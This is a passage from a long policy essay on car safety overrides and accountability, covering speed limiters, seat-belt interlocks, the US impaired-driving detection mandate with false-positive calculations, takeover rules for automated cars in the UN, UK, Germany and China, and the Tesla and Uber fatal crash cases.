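The device still limits the car when someone else in the family drives it. It also cannot detect when the driver is speeding up to get out of a lorry's path. If its map wrongly shows a 30 mph limit on a fast road, she cannot override it by pressing harder on the accelerator, as a European driver could. The company that supplies the map and the state that orders her to rely on it should then be accountable for a crash that the low speed causes.

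### The case for limiting everyone

Some philosophers would fit every car with a limiter. Their argument starts with the people whom speeding puts at risk:

1. Drivers speed often, and in doing so they impose a risk of serious harm on pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists.
2. The state already punishes speeding because of that risk.
3. If the risk justifies punishing drivers afterwards, it also justifies fitting cars with a device that prevents the harm.

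*Need for speed?* defends the strongest version, in which the law would require, with few exceptions, a limiter that makes it impossible to exceed the speed limit. Its argument relies on the Principle of Required Prohibition, which has four elements. The first is that the state can significantly reduce the harm people do to others by using a product illegally if it regulates how manufacturers design and make the product. The focus on illegal use matters because a limiter set to the legal limit takes away only what the driver had no right to do. She still steers, brakes and chooses any lower speed.

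Critics may call this paternalism, meaning that the state interferes with people for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people may coerce someone only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. A speed limiter passes this test fairly easily because much of the harm it prevents is to other people, and automatic braking for pedestrians passes it even more easily.

The reply is weaker on an empty desert road at night, where the driver is almost the only person at risk. Speeding is illegal there too, but defending the limiter on that ground works only if the speed limit itself is justified, and a limiter enforces a bad limit as strictly as a good one.

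Another objection is that limiters create some risk of their own. A driver who has misjudged an overtake may need to accelerate to finish it. Supporters answer that drivers should accept a small extra risk to themselves to reduce the much larger risk they impose on others. This is persuasive about the driver's own risk, but the people in the oncoming car share the danger, and their driver may have been keeping to the limit.

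The most practical difficulty is that a limiter can have the wrong speed limit. The argument from illegality covers only speeds that really are illegal, so it does not justify blocking a driver who is within the true limit, or one who has a lawful excuse for exceeding it, such as a medical emergency. A court can consider that excuse afterwards, but a limiter that drivers cannot override makes no exception for it at the time.

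Drivers can override the European system by pressing harder on the accelerator, which deals with all of these objections but also lets determined speeders keep speeding. Court orders deal with some of those drivers. A limiter that drivers can override, with a hard limiter only for people who have shown that they will abuse the override, seems easier to defend than a hard limiter for everyone, at least until the maps are much more reliable.

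### The car that would not start

Seat belts are a harder case for Mill's principle because they mainly protect the wearer. The best-known failure of a compulsory override also involved seat belts.

For the 1974 model year, federal rules led carmakers to fit most new American cars with a seat-belt interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. A heavy bag of shopping on the passenger seat could trigger the interlock, and the driver then had to buckle the bag in to start the car. Some owners disconnected the device or left the belts permanently fastened and sat on them.

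In October 1974, Congress passed and President Ford signed a law that barred the regulator from requiring interlocks and limited belt buzzers to eight seconds.

This was also a revocation, but a collective one. Drivers could not lawfully switch off the interlock themselves, so they complained to people who could abolish the requirement. A European driver who dislikes speed assistance can switch it off in her own car without affecting anyone else's. In 1974 the objectors got rid of the interlock for everybody, including people who were content with it or would have got used to it in a few months.

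FMVSS 127 faces less political danger than the interlock did, because drivers encountered the interlock every time they started the car, while they notice automatic braking only when it acts. The danger would grow if false braking became common. The F-16 pilot warned that a single false pull-up would lead pilots to switch off their ground-collision system. Drivers without a switch would have to complain to their representatives instead.

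Congress relaxed the ban in 2012, so manufacturers may now choose to use an interlock to meet a safety standard. The regulator still cannot require one for seat belts, although the law that ended the first attempt is more than fifty years old and wearing a belt has long been normal. Any later rule that stops a car from starting, including one aimed at drunk drivers, has to take account of voters who remember being stranded by their own car or can easily imagine it.

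## Cars that would refuse an impaired driver

In Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, Congress directed NHTSA to require that new passenger vehicles detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. A driver's objection is good evidence that the car is wrong when it brakes for something that isn't there. It is much weaker evidence when the car judges her impaired, because drunk and sober drivers alike will say that they are fit to drive.

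### What the law requires

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes the law's definition. Manufacturers may combine two methods or use either alone:

- The car monitors the driver's performance to "accurately identify whether that driver may be impaired".
- The car detects whether her blood alcohol has reached the legal limit, 0.08 grams per decilitre.

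Both methods must be passive, which NHTSA interprets as working without direct action from anyone in the car. The driver does not blow into a tube or press a button, so she never agrees to the test.

An alcohol sensor could keep the car from moving, whereas a system that looks for swerving can intervene only after the driver has set off. Monitoring also covers drivers who may be impaired by tiredness rather than drink. NHTSA's earlier notice with the same title, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), covered alcohol, drowsiness and distraction. It left out drugs because the technology was immature and nobody had suitable tests.

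Opponents call the system a "kill switch". Russ Fulcher, an Idaho congressman, told Corr (2026) that it would let "a third party" shut off a driver's vehicle. The definition does not require this, and the car's own equipment could make the decision. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) points out that the law does not authorise tracking, access to driving data, or remote shutdown by the government or police. But not authorising these things is different from forbidding them, and the definition would not stop a manufacturer from storing the readings. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it still has to solve.

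### Why there is still no rule

The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule by late October 2026. Once the rule is final, manufacturers will have at least two years to comply, which supports the Consumer Reports headline *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*.

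The delay matters because in 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. NHTSA says it is committed to the rule, but its February report gives no date and describes several obstacles.

No production car can yet passively detect whether a driver has reached the legal alcohol limit. NHTSA has worked with an industry body since 2008 on sensors that measure alcohol from breath or touch, and some states have put breath sensors in test vehicles. Most driver-monitoring cameras check for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness rather than alcohol impairment.

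NHTSA also needs a test that is objective enough for a manufacturer to know beforehand whether its car will pass. The agency has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath, but there are no production cars with alcohol sensors to try it on. It also has not decided what a moving car should do when it detects an impaired driver. It has considered warnings, lower speeds, and stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, but stopping in the lane may itself cause a crash.

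Brown, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program*, showed that data from inside the vehicle can be used to detect alcohol, drowsiness and distraction and, to a large degree, tell them apart. That may be good enough for issuing a warning, but preventing a car from starting requires much better evidence.

### How many blocked drivers would be sober

Even a very accurate detector can block many sober people if few drivers are drunk. Let p be the share of trips with an impaired driver, d the share of impaired drivers whom the system blocks, and f the share of sober drivers whom it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked drivers who are sober is:

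(1 − p) × f / [(1 − p) × f + p × d]

Suppose that 0.5% of trips have an impaired driver, and that a system detects 99% of impaired drivers and wrongly flags 0.1% of sober ones. In 100,000 trips, it would block 495 of the 500 impaired drivers and about 100 of the 99,500 sober ones, so about 17% of the drivers it blocked would be sober.

The result is worse using the estimates NHTSA cites of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year, which make p only about 0.056%. The same detector would block about 126 million impaired trips and 227 million sober ones, so about 64% of blocked drivers would be sober. The average licensed driver would face a false intervention about once a year.

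NHTSA gives a lower estimate, saying that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers blocked and impaired drivers let through. But 0.1% of 227 billion trips is 227 million, and the agency does not explain the difference. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a car that never refused anybody would be right on 99.94% of trips.

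The estimate of impaired trips is probably too low, because it comes from a 2020 survey in which people reported their own drunk driving, and the pandemic kept many people at home that year. Even so, reaching 0.5% would take more than 1.1 billion impaired trips a year, about nine times the estimate.

The same detector does much better on groups in which impairment is common. The last two shares of impaired drivers below are invented for comparison:

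| Drivers tested | Share impaired | Share of positive results from sober drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, using NHTSA's figures | 0.056% | 64% |
| Everyone, in the first example | 0.5% | 17% |
| People convicted of drunk driving | 5% | 2% |
| People arrested for drunk driving | 80% | 0.03% |

If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, only one sober driver in a million would fail both, which would cut false blocks to about 227,000 a year while lowering detection only from 99% to 98%. But some errors will repeat. A camera that mistakes a drooping eyelid for drunkenness will probably do so again a minute later, and the same driver may be wrongly blocked every morning.

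Even 227 million false blocks might be worth accepting on a simple cost-benefit count. MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, that the law would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. NHTSA puts the cost of a road death at about $14.1 million. At that value, the benefit from preventing deaths alone would exceed the harm from false blocks unless each block cost more than about $620 on average. Most would cost far less, perhaps a taxi fare or a lost hour, but a few would lead to a death. This calculation assumes that the system achieves everything its supporters hope for, and it ignores that sober people would bear the burden of stopping drunk ones.

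### Attempts to stop the rule

On 22 January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment by Thomas Massie that would have barred spending on Section 24220. The vote was 164–268, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026) reports that 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats voted against the amendment.

The issue returned in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 33–26 for an amendment that would prevent implementation but keep money for research (*Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act*, 2026). MADD says that under the amendment's wording, the transport secretary "may study" the technology.

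That amendment has not become law. Smith (2026) reports in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that the Senate's own transport funding bill was still a committee draft in mid-November and that temporary funding runs until 11 December. A separate repeal bill, in FastDemocracy's *No Kill Switches in Cars Act* (2025), went to a House committee in February 2025, with no further action listed in June 2026. Congressmen Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, also drafted one-sentence repeals in spring 2026 as amendments to other bills. For now NHTSA must still write the rule, but Congress may yet take away the money for it.

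### Driving as agreement to a test

American drunk-driving law already relies on implied consent. State statutes treat anyone who drives on public roads as having agreed to take an alcohol test if lawfully arrested on suspicion of drunk driving. A driver can still refuse the test, but she will usually lose her licence for a time, and in many states prosecutors can use the refusal as evidence.

In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the US Supreme Court limited the consent to testing that states can infer from driving. Danny Birchfield had refused a blood test and William Bernard a breath test, and their states had made refusal a crime. The Court held that police may require a breath test without a warrant after a lawful arrest for drunk driving, because the test intrudes very little. A blood test pierces the skin and leaves the police with a sample, so they generally need a warrant for one.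 The Court reversed Birchfield's conviction and upheld Bernard's. It left in place civil penalties for refusing, such as losing a licence, but held that states cannot treat driving as consent to a blood test when refusing the test is a crime.

Consent therefore mattered less than the name of these statutes suggests. Bernard lost because the Court treated the breath test as an ordinary part of an arrest, which did not require his agreement. A third driver, Steve Beylund, had agreed to a blood test after an officer told him that the law required it. The Court sent his case back for the state court to reconsider whether he had agreed voluntarily, since what the officer told him was partly inaccurate.

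Wisconsin went further and presumed that an unconscious driver had not withdrawn consent. In *Mitchell v. Wisconsin* (2019), the Supreme Court's leading opinion justified taking an unconscious driver's blood mainly by the urgency of the situation and did not rely on that presumption.

A police test gathers evidence that the driver can challenge before a court decides whether to convict her, while a car that refuses to start acts on its result at once. Police also need grounds for an arrest, so few of the people they test are sober. Section 24220 would cover everyone on every trip. A driver can refuse the police test if she accepts the penalty, but the only sure way to refuse the car's test would be to keep an older car or not drive.

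*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) is a closer precedent for testing everyone. The Supreme Court held that drug and alcohol tests carried out by private railways under federal rules were government searches. It upheld them without requiring suspicion of the individual worker, because an impaired worker could endanger so many people. The best argument for the car's test, as for speed limiters, is the danger to other people rather than the driver's consent.

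### Interlocks as the price of driving again

Alcohol interlocks already stop some people from starting their cars. The driver blows into a handset, and the engine will not start if her breath alcohol is above a low threshold, typically about a quarter of the legal limit. She must also give more breath samples during the journey. If she fails one, the device records the failure and may sound the horn, but it does not cut the engine, which avoids a sudden stop in traffic. NHTSA describes interlocks as "proven effective" for people with previous drunk-driving convictions.

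Courts and licensing authorities often make an interlock a condition of driving again, so the driver accepts it under pressure, as with a court-ordered speed limiter. Still, she agrees to a particular device for a set period, learns how to use it, and knows when it is testing her. A driver covered by Section 24220 might do none of these things.

Politicians hesitate to require interlocks even for convicted drivers. In August 2026, California lawmakers weakened a bill by removing the requirement for thousands of first-time offenders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *California DUI Bill Weakens Ignition Interlock Requirement* (2026). Imposing a passive sensor on everybody is less inconsistent with this reluctance than it sounds, because the sensor would be much less trouble than blowing into a handset. But drivers with no conviction have given the state no comparable reason to restrict them.

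Some people might choose a car that would refuse to let them drive impaired. IIHS plans to include features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. A buyer who picks a car because it will refuse her when she is drunk has consented in advance, which is a much better basis for the override than owning a car that has the feature because the law required it.

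### Who answers for a wrong decision

Michigan congressman John James has objected, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, that a mistake could leave "someone stranded in an emergency". Suppose a sober mother's car won't start while her child is having a severe allergic reaction. If the sensor was defective or fell short of the federal standard, the manufacturer should be held responsible for what happens.

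If the sensor met the standard, nobody may have to compensate the family. Any workable standard will allow some false alarms, so a car can comply and still strand people. The manufacturer would say that it built what the law required. NHTSA would have chosen the permitted error rate, but federal law generally protects agencies from damages claims over policy choices like this. A public compensation fund, like the American one for people injured by vaccines, would at least keep the family from bearing the whole loss from a rule made for everyone's benefit.

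When the car fails to detect a driver's impairment and starts, she remains accountable for choosing to drive. Based on NHTSA's figures, this would happen on about 1.3 million trips a year with 99% detection. People may start to treat the car as a sobriety test. Some drivers in Itoh's experiments stopped judging danger for themselves and waited for the alarm, and a person who has had several drinks may likewise decide she must be fine because the engine started.

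Someone she injures might also sue the manufacturer. Meeting a federal safety standard does not currently protect a manufacturer from such claims by itself. The *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, a bill from two Republican U.S. senators, would bar claims that a manufacturer should have gone beyond the applicable standards. Under the bill, a victim could probably still argue that the sensor was faulty, but not that a better one would have caught the driver.

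### What an emergency bypass would cost

A bypass button would let the driver start the car after the system had blocked it. Her opinion of her own sobriety is unreliable, but she may know something the car's sensors have not detected, such as that a wildfire is approaching. This applies to impaired drivers too. A woman who has drunk three glasses of wine may be safer driving away from a violent partner than staying in the house, in which case blocking her would be the wrong decision even if the sensor had measured the alcohol correctly.

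Drunk drivers without an emergency would press the button too. Suppose they did so on 10% of the 126 million impaired trips that the detector would block. About 12.6 million more impaired trips would go ahead, ten times as many as the detector missed, and effective detection would fall from 99% to 89%. If the bypass reduced the estimated 10,000 lives saved each year by a tenth, about 1,000 more people would die each year.

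A bypass could also save some of the 227 million sober drivers whom the car blocked. It would save more people than it killed if at least one in 227,000 of those false blocks would otherwise have led to a death. If a second, independent test cut the number of false blocks to 227,000, at least one in 227 would have to lead to a death, which seems far too many to expect. The case for a bypass is therefore strongest when the sensors are poor, which would presumably be in the first years of the rule.

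The button could allow a single journey at reduced speed instead of restoring full control. That may fit the law's wording, which lets a car "limit" driving instead of preventing it. The driver could have to explain herself afterwards, much as a pilot who breaks a rule in an emergency must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. She would have little to fear from this if she was sober, but if she was drunk, pressing the button would show that she had ignored the car's refusal.

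But a driver can be made to explain a bypass only if there is a record of it, and many opponents of the law fear such records. Keeping the record inside the car and requiring a warrant to read it would help, though drivers would still have to trust the manufacturer not to copy it.

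## Automated driving and the order to take back control

Drivers usually stay accountable even when their cars act against their wishes, but some lawmakers want a company to be accountable for automated driving while the car has control. Handing control back to a person complicates this arrangement. In Britain, a person who ignores the order to take over will become accountable again when the time to respond runs out, even if she has not touched the wheel.

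Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the car may steer and brake, but the person is still driving and must watch the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the person must take over when told to. At level 4, it can drive within its limits without a person ready to take over, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere.

### How a car hands back control

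The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and do not allow pedestrians or cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. A transition demand under the regulation works like this:

1. **Trigger.** The car issues a demand when it approaches something it cannot handle. If it knows about the event beforehand, as with a motorway exit, it must leave itself enough time to stop first. For roadworks, bad weather or a fault, it issues the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It also does so if the driver unbuckles her belt or leaves her seat for more than a second.
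2. **Alert.** The car displays a picture of hands on a steering wheel and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on its built-in screen stops.
3. **Escalation.** Within four seconds the alert becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving.
4. **Takeover.** The driver takes hold of the wheel, and the system switches off once it confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road. She can also steer firmly, brake or accelerate while holding the wheel, or use the off switch.
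5. **Stop.** If she does not respond, the car starts to stop by itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in its own lane unless it can reach somewhere safer. The driver can still take over while it slows down.

At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. After a severe fault, the car may begin stopping immediately, so the regulation does not guarantee the driver ten seconds.

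The car may take longer to begin stopping if the driver is asleep. It monitors her for signs that she is available, such as blinking or head movements, and a manufacturer may let 30 seconds pass without enough of them before the car must warn her. The warning may last 15 seconds before the car demands that she take back control. With the 10 seconds that follow the demand, someone who dozes off could travel for 55 seconds, or almost two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. The car is still driving itself during that time, so the delay is dangerous mainly if the car meets something it cannot handle.

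The regulation has a better basis for consent than the rules on automatic braking or speed assistance, because the system is off every time the driver starts the car and comes on only if she deliberately activates it. Activating it shows that she agreed to let the car drive, but it is weaker evidence that she agreed to stop whatever she was doing and take over within ten seconds, unless someone had explained that requirement to her.

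She also cannot always override the car. The regulation's introduction says the driver can override the system "at any time", but a later paragraph lets the car reduce or suppress her steering, braking or accelerating if it detects that her input is about to cause a collision. This is a hard protection, so it could block an escape like the one in Inagaki's petrol tanker example.

The car must record each time it suppresses a driver's input. It also records when the system was on, when and why it demanded that the driver take over, and how the driver did so. These records should settle many arguments about who was driving. But the timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, which could matter if a crash happened just as the ten seconds ran out. The records also do not show whether the driver understood the alert.

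### Stopping for a driver who has passed out

Cars with less automation need a separate way to stop, because the driver may be steering when she loses consciousness. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, allows a "risk mitigation function" for this. Once the car confirms that the driver is unresponsive, the function steers for a limited time to bring the car to a safe stop. Steering assistance covered by this regulation must let the driver override it at any time by a deliberate action, such as turning the wheel.

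Japan's transport ministry published guidelines for emergency stop systems in 2016, after several crashes in which drivers had fallen ill. The first version covered cars and buses that stop in their lane, and a later one covered vehicles that pull over to the side of the road. The driver can trigger the stop by pressing a button, or the vehicle can trigger it after detecting that something is wrong with her. On a bus, a passenger can press a button too.

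The passenger's button lets someone with no authority over the bus override its driver. On coaches made by Hino, a Japanese bus maker, braking starts about three seconds after a passenger presses the button, so that a healthy driver can cancel it. If the driver presses her own button, the coach brakes at once.

Garmin's Autoland also treats a lack of response as a sign of incapacitation, but a car can act much sooner because it only has to stop. A false intervention is still dangerous, since a car stopped in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. It is therefore worth letting drivers cancel the intervention, even if a few confused drivers cancel it when they shouldn't.

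### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge". This is a person who sits where she could control an authorised self-driving car but is not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. She commits no offence through the way the car drives, so she is not guilty if it runs a red light.

According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the user-in-charge must still stay awake, in the driving seat and under the alcohol limit. She does not have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, but not her phone.

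Her immunity has four exceptions. She can be liable for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if she chooses to get out and leave it there. She also loses the immunity if she has deliberately tampered with the car, or knows that someone else has, and then uses the feature where it is not authorised. The most important exception applies when the car has properly issued a transition demand and the time to respond has run out.

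Suppose a car approaches roadworks and orders its user-in-charge to take over. She is watching a film and reacts too late, so the car stops in a live lane, where a lorry hits it. Her immunity ended with the transition period. But the Act also requires the government to set rules for how the car must deal safely with a user who does not respond. If stopping there broke those rules, she is still immune for what resulted.

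The Act also protects someone who takes over too late to avoid an offence. If the car created the situation that led to the offence, she is not guilty unless her own driving after she took the wheel fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". How far this protects her will depend largely on whether courts count the fact that she was watching a film two seconds earlier as one of those circumstances.

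To rely on the immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence would come from the car's records, which she probably cannot read without the manufacturer's help. If she argues that the car failed to stop safely, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt.

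Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal. If the car makes a mistake, the government can fine the company, order it to correct the problem or provide redress, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, but the Act does not make the company guilty of careless driving. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies as a result.

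An order to fix the whole fleet seems better suited to software than a driving conviction, because a fault in one car probably exists in thousands of others. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer pay compensation when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer may also have to compensate the person in the driving seat, and it can recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

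Nobody in Britain has the immunity yet. The government cannot authorise a car until a statement of safety principles is in effect, and it only opened its consultation on a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The draft principles do not cover handing control back to the person, so other rules will have to.

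Some parts of the Act take effect sooner. Permits for automated passenger services have been legally available since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. Restrictions on marketing driver assistance as self-driving take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. These restrictions matter because a driver who mistakes a level 2 system for a self-driving one will wrongly think the immunity covers her.

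### Germany keeps a driver, China would charge the manufacturer

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. Whoever switches on the automated system and uses it is still legally the driver. She may turn her attention away from the road, but section 1b requires her to stay alert enough to take over "without delay" when the system prompts her to.

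The driver must also take over without any demand if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended. This duty is hard to reconcile with her right to look away, because someone reading a book would notice a burst tyre or a violent hailstorm but not a missing lane marking.

Under German law, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to people the vehicle injures even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault but lets her prove otherwise, and a record of the system's activity could help her do so. Victims therefore have someone to claim from without having to understand the software. A separate 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas, under a human "technical supervisor" who can switch off the system remotely.

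China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law goes further in making companies accountable. The national legislature first considered it on 25 August 2026, and MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 26 September. If a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving function is active, the manufacturer or importer must deal with the violation. A company that says the function did not contribute to the violation must prove it, according to The Beijing News' *道路交通安全法拟修订* (2026). British law instead puts the first burden of proof on the person in the car, who has much less access to the evidence than the company.

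Law professor Zhang Li told Yicai in *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026) that he understood dealing with a violation to mean more than paying a penalty. He thought the main aim was to make companies improve their technology. Another professor, Zheng Fei, said later regulations would have to supply the details.

They will need to settle who is accountable after a person ignores a transition demand. If the only test is whether the function is active, the company would still be accountable while the car slows to a stop, because the system is still driving. In Britain, the user-in-charge would already have lost her immunity by then. The Chinese test is simpler and gives companies a reason to make their alerts effective, but it gives the person less reason to respond.

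The draft treats a car with only driver assistance as an ordinary car. This applies to most Chinese buyers, since 70.5% of new cars in 2026 came with level 2 driver assistance, according to Legal Daily's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026). The first two level 3 models were approved only in December 2025, for trials in Beijing and Chongqing. If a car runs a red light while its level 2 system is on, the driver gets the fine and the penalty points.

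In September 2025, a driver who had been drinking switched on his car's driver assistance, used a device that made the system falsely detect a driver, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car eventually stopped in the road and blocked traffic. A court sentenced him to one month and 15 days' detention for dangerous driving, and China's Supreme People's Court made the case a guide for other judges. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports the principle that drivers keep full responsibility for safety after switching on such systems.

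He is easy to blame because he had defeated the system's check on him. The rule is harsher on someone who believed an advertisement. The draft would therefore ban exaggerated claims about automated driving. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor interviewed in China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), said that people who trusted driver assistance too much had failed to take over in time and had serious accidents.

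### Whether ten seconds is enough

In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over from an automated car when they felt ready. The drivers took between two and 26 seconds, the range that Calvert and colleagues cite. They typically took between four and five seconds if they had only been watching the road, and about six if they had been reading.

Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found a lower average time for taking back control, just under three seconds. But many of those studies put drivers in urgent situations where they had to react quickly or crash, so a short reaction time does not show that they had enough time.

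On these figures, ten seconds is enough for most people to take the wheel, though not for the slowest. If even 2% of transition demands took longer than that to answer, a commuter who received one on each of 450 trips a year would have her car begin stopping by itself about nine times a year. She would usually take over before it came to a halt, but if the transition period was also ten seconds, she would already have lost her immunity under the British rule each time.

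Drivers can also take the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. In a 2013 study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds to take over reacted faster than those given seven, but made worse decisions. A driver may therefore respond to a transition demand in three seconds and become accountable at once, but drive badly for the next half-minute.

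The attention check in Regulation 157 gives limited protection against this. A car can detect that the driver is looking at the road, but not that she has noticed the motorcycle beside her. Drivers who have had no demand for weeks might well respond more slowly than participants in simulators, who know that a demand is coming and that nobody can get hurt.

The British Act requires the transition period to be long enough for the person "to prepare to assume, and assume, control", but gives no number. The Department for Transport has asked whether it should set a minimum. It describes ten seconds as an international benchmark, but notes that the draft of the new global UN regulation left the manufacturer to justify its own figure.

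A minimum takeover period would be useful, because a company that is accountable for the driving only until the period ends has a reason to keep it short. The minimum could vary with the driver's state. The car already monitors the driver, so it could allow more time to someone who has been reading for an hour. Accountability could also return to the driver more slowly than control, with courts making allowance for mistakes in the first half-minute after the driver takes over, even if an alert driver would have avoided them. That would fit the evidence better than transferring all accountability at a single moment.

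### Tesla's third of the blame

At level 2, the driver is supposed to be driving the whole time, so there is no moment of taking back control. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury nevertheless found Tesla partly to blame.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, as Electrek reports. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*

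McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from braking but not from steering. Tesla argued that he had overruled the system and was solely to blame. The families' lawyers argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

Pressing the accelerator is weak evidence of explicit revocation here, because a man reaching for a phone may not be thinking about his foot. Regulation 157 treats the same action more cautiously in a self-driving car. If the driver presses the accelerator without holding the wheel, the system stays on and issues a transition demand. The regulation did not apply to McGee's car, but it shows that engineers can design for this mistake.

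Responsibility may be clearer when a driver presses the accelerator all the way down. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found a driver had done this before a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. But the driver may have meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal.

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026.

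Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber and its allies argue that the verdict would require carmakers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million if it were applied to Tesla's share of the compensation.

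Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". The jury did find this, but the finding does not decide whether Tesla deserved punishment. Punitive damages depend on how bad the company's own conduct was, and a company can behave very badly even when it is less than half responsible for an accident.

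The 33% is one jury's judgement about one crash, so it shouldn't be read as the usual share of fault in level 2 crashes. The division seems reasonable because McGee knew that he had stopped watching the road, and Tesla could have known that some of its customers would do so. China's Supreme People's Court similarly lets victims claim against both the driver and the manufacturer when a driver's fault and a defect in the car combine to cause harm.

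### The safety driver who was prosecuted

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Only Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver in the car, was prosecuted. She was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, on which she was streaming a television show.

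The car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but its software kept changing how it classified her. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it and Uber's driving system from interfering with each other. Uber had also reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one.

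The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers ineffectively and doing too little to prevent the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

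Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had agreed to the job and knew the car needed watching. Uber paid her to watch it, which gave her more reason than McGee to pay attention. But Uber decided how many people would watch, for how long, and what the car would do if they failed, so Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits her case well.

Part of the difference between the two outcomes comes from the kind of court. A civil jury can assign a third of the fault to one party and two-thirds to another, while a criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty. If prosecutors charge only the driver, nobody in that trial has to weigh the company's share. The British Act would make it less likely that the company's share goes unexamined, because a self-driving car's company would face a regulator even if no one prosecuted it.

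### What European law will change

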